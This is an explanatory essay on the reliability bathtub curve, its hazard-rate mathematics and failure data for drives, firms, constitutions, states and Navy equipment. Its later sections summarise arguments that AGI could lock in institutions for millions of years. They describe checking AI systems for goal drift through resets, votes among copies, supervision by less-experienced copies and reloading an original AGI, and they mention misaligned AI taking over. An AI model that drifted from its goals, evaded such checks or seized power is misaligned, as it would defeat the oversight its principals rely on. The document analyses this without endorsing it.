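# The reliability bathtub curve and whether maintained AI systems can avoid wear-out

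## Failure rates and the three phases of the bathtub curve

The bathtub curve shows how often items of one kind fail at each age. The failure rate starts high, drops to a low and fairly level stretch, and rises again late in life, so the curve looks like a bathtub seen from the side. Engineers draw it for mechanical parts, electronic components and whole systems. According to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), nineteenth-century insurers used early reliability theory to set profitable premiums on ships and lives, and the engineers' name for the first phase, infant mortality, comes from actuaries.

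In principle, the bathtub curve also fits anything else that starts, lasts a while and ends, such as a firm, a treaty or a constitution. It also matters for the newer idea of an AI-enforced arrangement, which is a constitution, treaty or set of rules that AI systems interpret, carry out and defend. Operators can copy software, check it against backups and replace the machines it runs on, so the failure rate of such an arrangement might never rise with age. Whether the rate would be low enough for the arrangement to last is a separate question, though the two are easy to confuse.

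### Survival, hazard and cumulative hazard

The mathematics uses three quantities. The first is the survival probability S(t), the chance that a unit is still working at age t. It starts at 1 and never increases.

The hazard rate h(t) is the chance, per unit of time, that an item that has survived to time t will fail in the next short interval. NIST compares it to a speedometer reading, which holds for that instant and may be different the next. If 1,000 disk drives begin their thirteenth month and 4 fail during it, the hazard rate at that age is about 0.4% a month, regardless of how many drives failed in the first year.

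The cumulative hazard H(t) is the hazard rate added up from the start to age t. To see how it connects to survival, cut the time into many short slices of length d. The chance of getting through one slice is about 1 − h·d, which for small d is almost exactly exp(−h·d). Getting through all of them means multiplying these factors, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. So:

H(t) = the integral of h from 0 to t

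S(t) = exp(−H(t))

h(t) = −(d/dt) ln S(t)

The hazard rate, the cumulative hazard and the fraction of units still working can each be calculated from either of the others. A cumulative hazard of 0.69 leaves half the units working, 1 leaves 37%, and 3 leaves 5%. Neither hazard is a probability. At a constant hazard rate of 0.11 a year, 10.4% of the units fail in a year rather than 11%, because the number at risk shrinks as units fail. Hazards from independent causes add, so engineers can split the bathtub curve into parts.

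### The causes behind each phase

Early failures come from defects present at the start, such as bad material, design blunders and assembly errors (Wilkins, 2002, *The Bathtub Curve and Product Failure Behavior*). The failure rate falls with age because the weak units leave the population (IEEE, *Failure Rate*). This phase lasts as long as the rate is falling, which can be years.

Random failures occur at a rate that does not depend on age. Wilkins describes them as "stress exceeding strength", as when a surge hits the power line. His clearest example is the soft error in computer memory, where a cosmic ray or an alpha particle flips a stored bit. New and old chips of the same design are equally exposed to these particles.

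Wear-out is a hazard rate that rises with age. In machines, the usual causes are fatigue, corrosion and the depletion of a material, such as the lubricant in a bearing. The definition specifies the shape of the curve but not the cause, so an institution can wear out too.

*AIReSim* (2026), which presents a reliability simulator for large AI training clusters, places most systematic faults (manufacturing problems, ageing) at the two ends of the curve and mostly random failures in the middle. But modern hardware has become so hard to test fully at the outset that systematic faults increasingly appear in the middle too.

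Burn-in, the practice of running parts for a while before selling them, has a different effect in each phase of the curve. In one example from Wilkins, a complex chip suffers mostly early failures, and about 3% of new chips fail within ten years. If the maker first runs the chips for the equivalent of three years and discards the failures, only about 0.6% of the rest fail in their next ten years. The same treatment doesn't help assemblies with a constant failure rate of 1% a year, since about 9.5% fail over ten years with or without it. Burn-in harms parts that wear out because it uses up some of their life.

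A flat stretch of the curve does not prove that failures have become random. Wilkins also plots failures for a kind of chip, with 27 in the first year and 6 over the next nine years. The plot looks like an early-failure phase followed by a flat one, but every failure came from a defect present at the start.

### The formula and a worked example

Adding one hazard for each phase gives the bathtub as a formula:

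h(t) = h0 + hI·exp(−t/τ) + hW·(t/η)^(β−1)

Here h0 is the constant rate of random failures. The early failure rate starts at hI and fades over a time τ. The wear-out term reaches hW at age η, and β sets how steeply it climbs. Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, uses the same three terms to plan spare parts for computers in orbit. He warns that a single average time between failures adequately describes the failure rate only where the constant term dominates.

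The exponent β is the shape parameter of the Weibull distribution, a standard model of lifetimes. At age t, the Weibull hazard is proportional to t^(β−1), so it falls with age when β is below 1, stays constant when β equals 1, and rises when β is above 1. The same family of curves can therefore model each phase with a different β. NIST gives the example of a fuel pump with a β of 1.5 and a characteristic life of 8,000 hours (the age by which 63% have failed, whatever the value of β). If a driver uses the pump 800 hours a year, it has about a 30% chance of failing within five years.

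Now take an invented arrangement with h0 = 0.01 a year, hI = 0.10 a year, τ = 5 years, hW = 0.05 a year, η = 100 years and β = 4. The cumulative hazard is

H(t) = h0·t + hI·τ·(1 − exp(−t/τ)) + hW·(η/β)·(t/η)^β

and the results run as follows.

| Age in years | Hazard rate per year | Chance of surviving to this age | The same without wear-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 0.012 | 50% | 50% |
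| 50 | 0.016 | 34% | 37% |
| 100 | 0.06 | 6% | 22% |
| 200 | 0.41 | about 2 in 10 billion | 8% |

The failure rate is lowest around year 26. A new arrangement has an even chance of lasting twenty years. The chance of lasting another twenty years is 79% for an arrangement that has already lasted twenty and 39% for one that has lasted eighty.

By year 100 the cumulative hazard is 2.75, made up of 1.0 from random failures, 0.5 from early failures and 1.25 from wear-out. Without wear-out it would be 1.5, and the probability of surviving to year 100 would be exp(−1.5), or about 22%.

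Demographers use nearly the same sum for human deaths, in a model that Siler published in 1979, but its last term rises exponentially. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (Patricio, 2026) fits this model to Swedish women. The early-life term reduced their life expectancy at birth by 4.3 years in 1900, but by less than 0.01 years in 2020. The early-life phase had almost disappeared, yet this explains only 15% of the 27.9-year rise in life expectancy in the fits over that period. The benefit of eliminating one phase depends on the risks in the other phases.

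The numbers in such a formula also transfer poorly from one set of equipment to another. Simulations of data storage have often used a ready-made bathtub curve with three Weibull terms. Amer and Long (2026), in *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*, tested this curve on the records of 504,624 drives at the storage company Backblaze, and it predicted 2.4 times as many failures as occurred. Much equipment never follows the full curve, which is less common than textbooks suggest. The formula is best used to distinguish three kinds of risk.

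### Not wearing out and lasting are different things

The last column of the table shows that an arrangement without wear-out still has a 78% chance of failing within a century. If early failures are removed too, leaving only the constant 1% a year, the half-life is 69 years (ln 2 divided by 0.01), and the chance of reaching a thousand years is about 1 in 22,000. This arrangement never ages, so if it lasted 900 years it would be in as good a condition as it was after one, but a constant risk of 1% a year still makes failure likely over centuries.

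To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a system must have a cumulative hazard of no more than 0.69 over that time. At a constant rate, that is about 7 in 10 million a year, some 14,000 times lower than 1% a year. A system with any constant hazard rate above zero has no chance of lasting forever.

A system can also be wearing out and still last a long time. Suppose its hazard rate rises linearly from zero to 1.4 per million per year over a million years. Because its hazard rate keeps rising, the system is by definition wearing out the whole time, yet it has the same even chance of surviving the million years.

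Product data sheets routinely present failure rates in a form that looks like a lifespan. Wilkins gives the example of a device with a mean time between failures of 3.5 million hours, or 400 years. That figure only restates a failure rate of 0.25% a year during the flat phase. The devices will wear out long before 400 years have passed, so a low failure rate today is weak evidence about the rate much later.

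It would also be very hard to confirm by observation that an arrangement had reached a rate of 7 in 10 million a year. At that rate, one failure occurs on average in every 1.4 million years of operation, added up across all the arrangements observed. NIST calls the general problem a paradox, because the more reliable a product is, the harder it is to collect the failures needed to prove its reliability. The precision of an estimate depends on the number of failures seen, so a test in which 5 units out of 10 fail is more informative than one in which 2 out of 1,000 do.

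Amer and Long studied half a million drives, but only 2% of the operating time came from drives more than eight years old. Models whose predictions agreed for the next three years differed by up to 18 percentage points on survival to fifteen years. Anyone who claims that a system has a tiny hazard rate over very long periods has to argue mainly from the ways it could fail, because its track record will be too short.

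### The curve describes a population

A bathtub curve describes the failure rate of a population of units, and the risk of failure for any one unit may not follow the same curve. This matters most for the falling part. A fleet's failure rate may drop with age because each unit becomes less likely to fail, or because the weak units fail first and the sturdier ones remain.

In a classic 1963 study, the statistician Frank Proschan found that the air-conditioning system on each Boeing 720 airliner he studied failed at a constant rate, but that the rate differed between planes. The pooled data therefore showed a falling failure rate, although no individual plane's rate was falling. Lindqvist (2006), in *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems*, counts Proschan's paper among the first treatments of such differences in the theory of repairable systems. Disk drives also vary,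 and Amer and Long cite earlier work by Elerath in which production batches of a single drive model had characteristic lives that differed by a factor of about eight.

Patricio proves that the early term in the formula can arise entirely in this way. He supposes that each individual is born with some number of hidden flaws, each of which kills at a constant rate throughout the individual's life. With the numbers from the worked example, arrangements start with half a flaw each on average, each flaw carries a hazard of 0.2 a year, and about 39% of arrangements have at least one flaw. The average early hazard starts at 0.10 and fades over five years, exactly as in the example. No individual arrangement becomes safer. The average falls because most of the arrangements with flaws fail, and by year 20 fewer than 1% of the survivors have one.

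The total figures cannot show whether each arrangement's risk declines as it matures or the weak arrangements merely drop out. Patricio acknowledges this, and it limits what anyone can conclude from a falling curve. If arrangements mature, the founders of a new one can expect it to grow sturdier with time. If the weak ones merely drop out, the new one is sound or flawed from the first day, and waiting only helps its founders find out which. Surviving for twenty years would then be evidence that they built it well.

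### What counts as failure

These rates are meaningless without a definition of failure. The standard engineering definition is "loss of ability to perform as required", from *failure* (2017), an entry in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary. It doesn't specify who sets the requirements. NIST leaves that to the engineer and the customer. Backblaze counts a drive as failed if it broke or if staff removed it because they judged it likely to break, so the measured failure rate partly reflects a replacement policy.

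NIST reserves the term hazard rate for the first failure of units that nobody repairs. A system that breaks and returns to service has a rate of occurrence of failures instead. An arrangement has both, because its servers and offices can break down and return to service, perhaps thousands of times, while the arrangement continues. The hazard rate that matters for its survival is the rate of failures from which the arrangement does not recover.

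The failure rate of institutions can depend heavily on how failure is defined. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, sorted international economic organisations by whether they were still doing their job. About 52% were alive, meaning they met at least once a year and made some progress towards their mandate. About 10% were dead, with a secretariat on paper but no visible activity. She calls the remaining 38% zombies, because their offices stay open and they keep some activity going but make almost no progress towards their mandate. The share of failures is therefore 10% if failure means collapse and 48% if it means no longer doing the job. Datasets often miss even the collapses. The Organization of Central American States folded after 1973 and re-emerged under another name in 1993, yet one dataset Gray examined lists it as existing continuously from 1951 to 1992.

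An institution can also survive by changing its purpose. West African states founded ECOWAS in 1975 to integrate their economies. After achieving little in trade, it moved into security in 1990 and developed what many regard as the most effective peacekeeping structure in Africa. It is a success as an organisation, even though it failed at its founders' aim of freeing trade.

This last kind of case is the important one for an AI-enforced arrangement. The online essay *what is lock in* quotes several definitions of lock-in, including one that says some property of the world will very probably hold for a very long time. Anyone using that definition has to specify the property. Running hardware is the wrong choice, and so is an unaltered text, because AI systems that interpret a text can change its meaning in practice without changing its words. The physicist Jess Riedel, whom the essay also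 quotes, chooses the values of the ruling system, which must not change over time.

A workable definition is that the arrangement has failed once it no longer carries out and defends the rules its founders gave it, apart from changes made through its own amendment procedure. It may have collapsed, people may have learned to ignore it, or it may be enforcing something else with as much power as before. Failure in this sense can be good or bad, and includes the fall of a tyranny.

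The wider definition adds a hazard, which shortens the half-life. Suppose the chance of collapse is 1 in 1,000 a year and the chance of a lasting change of aims is 4 in 1,000. The half-life is about 690 years if we count only collapse and about 140 years if we count both.

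## The three phases in institutions, and the argument that AI enforcement removes the last

Researchers have estimated hazard rates for companies, constitutions and ancient states, using the same statistics that engineers apply to disk drives. Each phase of the bathtub curve has a plausible counterpart in an institution. A new institution has untested rules and few loyal people. At any age it can face a war or a financial crisis. Later it may decay through succession, corruption and accumulating rules. The evidence for this sequence is mixed, and the decay shows up in some kinds of institution but not others.

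### Early failures in new organisations

In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe gave the early phase its usual name, the liability of newness. As Nonprofit Quarterly summarises his reasons, members of a new organisation have to learn new roles, strangers need time to trust one another, and relations with outsiders are not yet stable. The people involved can fix these initial defects, unlike a flaw in a chip.

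Yang and Aldrich (2017), in *"The liability of newness" revisited*, tested the idea on businesses that people had only just begun working on, which they found through a 2005 survey that screened 31,845 people in the United States. Earlier studies had mostly relied on registers of established firms, which leave out ventures that collapse before anyone registers them. With those ventures included, the early failure rate was much higher than previous research had found.

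Yang and Aldrich also compared what founders started with and what they did afterwards. Only a few starting conditions lowered the risk of failure. Raising more money, setting up routines and gaining public recognition made much more difference. This is some evidence that young organisations become sturdier, and that the failure rate doesn't fall merely because the weak ones drop out. The result held after they controlled for financial performance, though founders may work harder on ventures they already believe in.

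Constitutions also often die young. The law professor Tom Ginsburg, who was studying about 760 national constitutions with the political scientist Zachary Elkins, told the Illinois News Bureau that "there is a lot of infant mortality" among them. But in I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), Elkins reports that the risk rises to about 27 deaths per 1,000 constitutions a year at age 15, then falls to about 20 by age 50. The divorce rate for Norwegian marriages follows a similar path, starting very low and peaking in the sixth year.

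Sociologists who found this shape in companies called it the liability of adolescence. They argued that a new firm can survive on its starting capital for a while, even if its prospects are poor. A constitution may be similarly protected while the coalition that wrote it holds together. The rise up to age 15 is technically wear-out, but it comes far too early to fit the bathtub curve.

The numbers are also rough. According to the publisher's summary of Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, only half of constitutions last more than nineteen years. If the hazard rate never went above 27 per 1,000, half would last at least 25 years, so the two figures presumably come from different methods or samples.

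### Shocks that depend on age and shocks that do not

Wars and other crises destabilise constitutions, as Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, found. An earthquake is no more likely to strike an old state than a young one, so shocks look like the random failures of the bathtub curve. The chance of surviving a shock may still depend on age. If serious shocks arrive at a constant rate r, and a shock at age t is fatal with probability q(t), the hazard rate is

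h(t) = r · q(t)

Suppose a serious shock arrives once every 20 years on average. If it destroys 5% of the young institutions it hits and 20% of the old ones, the hazard rate rises with age from 0.25% to 1% a year, even though the world is no more dangerous. These institutions are wearing out, although an outside shock causes every failure. The archaeologist Tim Kohler makes much the same point about ancient states in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. He argues that droughts and catastrophes are often just triggers, and that whether they bring down a society depends on its internal condition.

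Companies and states differ in how their risk of ending changes with age. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) studied more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies from 1950 to 2009 and found a roughly constant hazard rate, with a half-life of about ten years. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose steeply over about its first two centuries and then levelled off. Its sample contained 324 states, according to Washington State University.

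Neither result looks like a bathtub, because neither shows a high failure rate at the start. This may be due to how the researchers chose their samples. Daepp and colleagues count a company as born when it first reports sales in a database of listed firms, by which time it may have been trading for years. The states come largely from a dataset that Kemp (2024) describes in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*. It includes a state only if its authority could function without the ruler's charisma and its rule extended beyond a single city. A kingdom that fell apart with its founder would probably never enter the data. Yang and Aldrich found the same gap in the company registers.

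The flat curve for companies counts mergers and acquisitions as deaths. They account for 45% of the total, while bankruptcy and liquidation together account for only 8%. When Daepp and colleagues separated mergers from other deaths, both hazard rates were still roughly constant. But they doubt that the rate is the same for every company. At 10% a year, about 4,500 out of 100 million companies would reach their hundredth year and none would reach their two-hundredth. Several companies in Japan and Europe have lasted for centuries, so some must face a much lower risk than average. The Japanese builder Kongo Gumi, for example, dated from 578 and went into liquidation only in 2006.

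The rising curve for states is not settled either. An earlier study by Samuel Arbesman, which Kemp reviews, found a constant risk across 42 ancient empires, with an empire as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. The newer study has a larger sample, and Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports the same rise in a second database of 291 polities. Both make a rising risk more credible than a constant one. The levelling-off after two centuries is harder to interpret, because the risk to each state may have stopped growing or the frailer states may already have ended.

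### What decays in an old institution

Succession is the most obvious cause. Each new leader or generation may want something different from the last, and no founder can fully control who comes later. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman on whether AI could make institutions extremely long-lived, cites conflicting evidence on the size of the effect. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age. Both claims can be true if most dictators lose power for reasons other than aging but the deaths of a few long-serving ones change a great deal.

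Corruption is harder to measure. Scheffer and colleagues list growing inequality and extractive institutions (those that take wealth from the many to benefit a few) among the possible causes of declining resilience, along with environmental damage and increasing complexity. Their survival curves don't show which of these causes are responsible. Scheffer suggests that older states recover more slowly from disturbances, and some archaeological evidence supports this. Resilience describes how the Pueblo societies of what is now the south-western United States went through crises around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285 and took longer to recover each time. But in an interview for Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), Scheffer concedes that suitable data do not exist for most premodern states.

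Researchers who study companies call the build-up of rules the liability of senescence. Daepp and colleagues describe an ageing company as accumulating rules and stale relationships with customers and suppliers, which make it less agile and more expensive to reorganise. The economist Robin Hanson applies a similar view to software, legal systems and empires in *Will World Government Rot?*, on Overcoming Bias. The flat hazard rate for listed companies suggests that this burden need not increase the death rate, perhaps because old, inflexible companies are also large and have cash reserves.

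### Where the comparison with machines is weak

Amer and Long could draw on half a million disk drives, but there are far fewer institutions to count. According to The Local, only 14 of the 900 national constitutions ever enacted have reached the age of 100. Any hazard rate for constitutions in their second century therefore rests on at most 14 cases, and one more or one fewer revolution would change it noticeably.

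Engineers draw a bathtub curve for items of one kind, but Kemp's definition of a state covers both Egypt under the pharaohs and the modern United States. The end of a state can mean the collapse of government, a change of political form such as Rome's move from republic to empire, or a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another. Kemp acknowledges that the experts behind the dates share no definition. A rise in the hazard rate could therefore reflect more collapses or only more changes of ruling family.

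Unlike a pump, an institution can redesign itself. Ginsburg and James Melton, as The Local reports, think Norway's constitution has lasted two hundred years mainly because Norwegians can easily amend it. In their view, people replace a constitution that is too rigid to adjust. Design seems to matter for constitutions in general, since the publisher's summary of Elkins and colleagues says some features substantially lower the risk of death. But Scheffer told Resource that the form of government made very little difference to how long premodern states survived. Perhaps the ability to change matters more than the form an institution starts with. That ability also makes an institution's age ambiguous, because much of the text of a constitution amended hundreds of times may be far newer than its founding date.

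Scheffer adds that modern technology and economic cooperation may stabilise today's states, so the premodern pattern may not apply to them. The pattern is an even weaker guide to an AI-enforced arrangement, because none of these datasets contains one. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have no population of such arrangements to study, so they imagine one. They call an institution very stable if a hyper-informed observer who had watched millions of civilisations like ours would give it a very high probability of lasting for a very long time. This definition makes a hazard rate meaningful for an institution that may exist only once, but nobody can measure that rate.

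### The premises of *AGI and Lock-in*

Finnveden and colleagues argue that if artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed, people could build institutions that would very probably pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The values could be anything from a ban on certain weapons to reverence for a particular religion. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and they do not assume superintelligence.

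The paper's case consists mostly of reasons why what ended past regimes need not end such an institution. The case can be stated as five premises.

1. Founders can store their values without loss. Writing preserves words, but nobody can ask the authors of the Bible what they would think about a dilemma created by modern technology. Founders with AGI could store a whole mind instead. This might be a software copy of a human brain, or an AI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with them. Digital error correction would keep the stored data intact. This would remove the gradual loss of meaning as each generation passes values to the next, and much of the problem of succession, because the stored mind would not age or die.

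2. Engineers can align AI systems with those values. An aligned system, as the authors use the term, pursues the goal at least as competently as an exceptionally capable and motivated human, and any harm it does to the institution is accidental. These systems would replace the soldiers, police and officials whose personal ambitions often conflict with their orders. That would remove coups by the regime's own supporters, and with them the corruption of officials who use their positions for themselves.

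3. Resets, votes and supervision can catch drift. Even a correctly stored AI may change its aims as it learns about the world. For an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original AI, brief each one differently and let them compare their conclusions. Majority votes would cancel out random changes. An AI that had to learn on the job for a long time would work under copies that had learned less, which could block any catastrophic action. This would remove the changes of heart that people undergo through ageing, social pressure or new arguments.

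4. Copies can survive local disasters. The institution would keep its data, its AI systems and the resources needed for recovery in many places, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy it. A human regime can lose an irreplaceable leader to an accident or an assassin, but this one would have no irreplaceable member.

5. A dominant institution can resist rivals. With uncontested military and economic power, it could run far more loyal AI systems than there were people or disloyal AIs, and watch everyone as closely as necessary. That would remove foreign conquest and popular revolt. It would also stop a new technology from handing power to people with different values. The authors make exceptions for alien civilisations and for the eventual exhaustion of usable resources.

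These premises cover all three phases of the bathtub curve. The premise about alignment concerns early failures, because a misaligned AI would be a defect present from the start. Lossless storage and checks for drift would keep the hazard rate from rising with age. Spare copies and military dominance would lower the risk from shocks, which may be no greater for an old institution than for a new one.

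The argument needs to cover all three phases because its conclusion is about how long the institution lasts. If "very probably" means a 90% chance, then surviving a million years requires an average hazard rate of about 1 in 10 million a year, and surviving a trillion years requires about 1 in 10 trillion.

The paper also gives reasons why alignment might be easier for such an institution than for a company racing to build the most powerful AI. The institution could use human-level systems, which are easier to test and understand than superhuman ones. It could use very slow and expensive safety methods, because it would have no competitors. It could also tolerate small differences from the founders' values. For example, an AI enforcing a weapons ban could decide some borderline cases differently from its designers, as long as it stopped all the serious violations.

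Drift is harder to deal with because an institution has to distinguish it from learning. If the world has changed, an AI that gives a new answer may be applying its old values correctly. Finnveden and colleagues suggest some warning signs. The new judgment might contradict something clearly stated in the original values. A less experienced copy, given a short and accurate summary of the new position, might be sure that the position breaks a rule. Or copies might reach different conclusions just because they heard the same arguments in a different order. In each case the institution could investigate and modify its systems.

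If the disagreement could not be resolved, a cautious institution could choose a safe but mediocre option and keep its AI systems away from the troublesome argument. In the extreme, it could stop all philosophical, technological and social change, so that it would never meet a situation its founders had not foreseen. But it might then never develop the means to leave Earth before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable.

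### The authors' confidence in the argument

The authors write that the arguments for storing information and for resisting disruption "seem solid", but they are less certain that people could align AI systems and then keep them from drifting. They think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate every internal source of drift that it wanted to. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they have no argument that identifies and excludes all possible sources of drift.

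They are also especially confident about stability over millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could achieve that by stagnating completely. Lasting billions or trillions of years would require space travel and risk encounters with aliens or unforeseen physical events. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. Their more cautious estimate is a probability of at least 20% that such a society is feasible.

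That 20% is the authors' confidence that such a society is possible at all, not the chance that one would survive. If it is possible, a society built in the right way would have a high probability of lasting, and if it isn't, no design would achieve this. The chance that any particular AI-enforced arrangement will last a trillion years also depends on whether people choose to build it for that purpose and do it well.

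The paper makes no strong claim on those further matters. It argues that extreme stability is feasible, and stresses that this does not mean it is likely. Perhaps almost nobody would want an institution that they could not later change. Alignment might also fail before anyone could build one, in which case the paper predicts that misaligned AI systems would rule the world and human politics would not continue as before.

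They do not argue that such institutions would be desirable either. A stable institution with bad values could be a permanent catastrophe, while some stability might be necessary to protect basic human rights or democracy. They see promise in an institution that resists every source of change except a few that its founders endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. Such an institution could change a great deal without failing, because its own amendment procedure would permit the changes. They also note that constant resets and some kinds of tests would be seriously unethical if applied to human minds, and that AI systems might matter morally too.

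### MacAskill's AI-enforced constitution

The philosopher William MacAskill gives a shorter and more concrete version in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Suppose a single power dominates the world and wants to make a constitution permanent. It first trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It then gives the AGI the means to do so, for example by letting it run the country or by requiring all military and police robots to obey the constitution and consult the AGI when its meaning is unclear. It also stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in several places.

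In the last step, the ruling power reloads the original AGI to test whether its successors still have the same goals, since the systems that enforce the constitution from day to day will change as they learn. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to say what they meant by the US Constitution, instead of leaving the matter to the Supreme Court.

This scheme is supposed to prevent ageing by having the original AGI check the enforcing systems. Judges, by contrast, learn a constitution partly from earlier judges, so small shifts in meaning can build up over generations, and nobody from the founding is left to object. The original AGI would not have changed in storage. If its checks worked, the enforcing systems could drift from the founders' aims only as far as they could between checks, however many centuries had passed. There would then be no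 reason for the hazard rate to rise with age, though its level would depend on how often a check went wrong.

MacAskill thinks this could happen without a world government. A single country could lock in its own constitution, which could last indefinitely if the country kept a stable share of global power. Two countries could also bind themselves to a treaty. Each would need to verify that all the military and police AIs on both sides were loyal to the treaty, which would require much better methods of reading an AI's goals from its weights. He expects some such treaties would suit both sides because they would avoid the losses from war or economic conflict.

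He also goes further than Finnveden and colleagues and argues that lasting effects of this general kind are fairly likely. People in power have often tried to entrench themselves or their ideology, and he expects them to try again when AI gives them better tools. Rapid technological change would give them another reason, since they might need tight control to get through a dangerous period safely.

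They would not need a permanent solution at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can very probably hold on to power for ten years. They use those years to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. Suppose they have a 90% chance of getting through each stage, and each stage is twice as long as the one before. After seventeen stages, or 1.3 million years, the chance that they are still in power is about 17%. The chance stays that high because the risk per year halves with each stage.

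## Which maintained systems wear out

MacAskill's rulers need a yearly risk that keeps halving. Even keeping that risk constant requires maintenance that stops the hazard rate from rising with age. Since the 1960s, engineers have studied how well maintenance does this, mostly on aircraft, ships and computers. Most of the components they tracked showed no wear-out at the ages observed. But crews often replaced parts before they grew old, so the records are weaker evidence about later ages.

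### Six age patterns in aircraft components

Airlines once overhauled their equipment at fixed ages because they assumed it would otherwise wear out. According to Reliabilityweb's *U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data*, a task force of US regulators and airlines concluded in 1961 that reliability did not necessarily depend on the timing of overhauls. While United Airlines was lengthening the time between overhauls, its engineers plotted each component type's chance of failing in the next interval against the time since manufacture, overhaul or repair. *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978) sorted the curves into six patterns. The table below combines two of them in one row: a flat rate and a rate that rises briefly before levelling off.

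| Failure rate as the component ages | United Airlines, 1968 data | US Navy ships, 1982 | US Navy submarines, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, then flat, then wear-out (the bathtub) | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| Flat or slowly rising, then wear-out | 2% | 17% | 10% |
| Slowly rising throughout | 5% | 3% | 17% |
| Flat throughout, or after a brief initial rise | 21% | 48% | 65% |
| High, then flat or nearly flat | 68% | 29% | 6% |

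Only 4% of the airline's component types followed the bathtub curve. By far the most common pattern was a high early failure rate followed by a flat or nearly flat one. 89% of the types had no wear-out zone, compared with 92% in a Swedish aircraft study from 1973, 77% for the ships and 71% for the submarines. The airline and ship figures come from Reliable's *The Six Failure Patterns* and Zabawski's *Failure probability curves* (2018), and the submarine figures come from Reliabilityweb. Some shares were calculated by subtraction.

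Wear-out was more common at sea, partly because salt water corrodes equipment. Early failures were rarer there, perhaps because the Navy tests its vessels at length before they enter service and its records leave out failures during those trials. The failure pattern also depends on the kind of equipment. According to Reliable, Nowlan and Heap associated piston engines with a marked wear-out zone, turbine engines with a slowly rising failure rate, and electronics with early failures followed by a constant rate.

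These percentages, including the 89% of airline components with no wear-out zone, give every type of component the same weight. A machine can have hundreds of components that never wear out and still reach the end of its life because one does. In an airliner that one may be the metal structure, where many small fatigue cracks can develop at the same time. The FAA's *Aging Airplane Program* (2010), a rule from the US aviation regulator, requires the companies responsible for certain existing airliner designs to set a limit of validity, which is in effect a maximum number of flights or flying hours for the airframe. Beyond that limit, the evidence behind the structural maintenance programme no longer applies.

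### What overhauls hide

The main confounder in all these studies is early replacement. An airline that replaces a part every five years never learns how the part would behave at ten. Zabawski points out that a component with early failures followed by a flat failure rate looks the same as one with a bathtub curve until someone runs it to failure. Some of the airline's 68% may therefore follow a bathtub curve but be replaced before they wear out.

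In the submarine study, the Navy's maintenance planners examined 52 types of component, from simple valves to torpedo tubes and refrigeration plants. For each age, they divided the number of recorded failures by the number of components that had reached that age during the period studied. Earlier engineers had deliberately set overhaul intervals well short of the expected wear-out age, usually on the advice of manufacturers and without much failure data. In the early 1980s the Navy lengthened many of these intervals. According to Reliabilityweb, most of the component types that showed no wear-out had once had intervals half as long, so they had been running to about twice the old age limit.

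This persuaded the Navy to cancel many overhauls. One was the replacement of the hydraulic cylinders in Trident submarines' torpedo tubes every 160 months. Dropping it would save $2.3 million over the life of the class if the cylinders' failure rate stayed flat. According to Reliabilityweb's *RCM, the Navy Way for Optimal Submarine Operations*, attack submarines spent 22% of their lives in repair depots in 1994 and 12% about a decade later. But Tim Allen, the Navy analyst who wrote both accounts, warns that nobody can project failure rates beyond the ages in the study, so the cancelled overhauls might prove necessary at ages that no component has reached yet.

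The way the analysts counted age also concealed some wear-out. One component, the desurger, damps pressure surges with a rubber bladder whose failure rate jumped at 133 months, or about eleven years. For most of the study, the analysts reset a component's age to zero only at planned overhauls. The desurger's failure rate then appeared to rise slowly and steadily, because many of the desurgers counted as old had new bladders. Sudden wear-out showed up when the analysts also reset the age at some of the unplanned repairs.

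A component can show no wear-out in a study like this and still wear out on the timescale that matters for a constitution. The planners treated a failure rate as flat unless it rose by more than 0.3 percentage points a year and age explained at least a tenth of the variation. At that slope, an annual failure rate of 10% takes 33 years to reach 20%, which is slow enough to ignore on a vessel that retires after a few decades. Over three centuries, the same slope would add 90 percentage points.

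Maintenance doesn't always make a component as good as new, either. The planners found that overhauling an ageing air dehydrator would bring little improvement over leaving it alone. CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, followed individual aircraft parts through repeated repairs and found that their reliability dropped quickly over the first few repair cycles and then stabilised.

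Ageing can also show up as more maintenance work instead of more failures. RAND's *Aging Aircraft* reviews earlier maintenance research and reports that base and depot work on aircraft consistently grew as they aged, as did engine overhaul work. If owners keep adding maintenance, the failure rate can stay flat while the system ages, so a flat rate alone is not enough to conclude that ageing has stopped.

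### Doubts about the start of the curve

In *A critical look at the bathtub curve*, Klutke, Kiessler and Wortman (2003) criticize the left-hand end of the curve, arguing that a real product's hazard rate is unlikely to fall from the very start.

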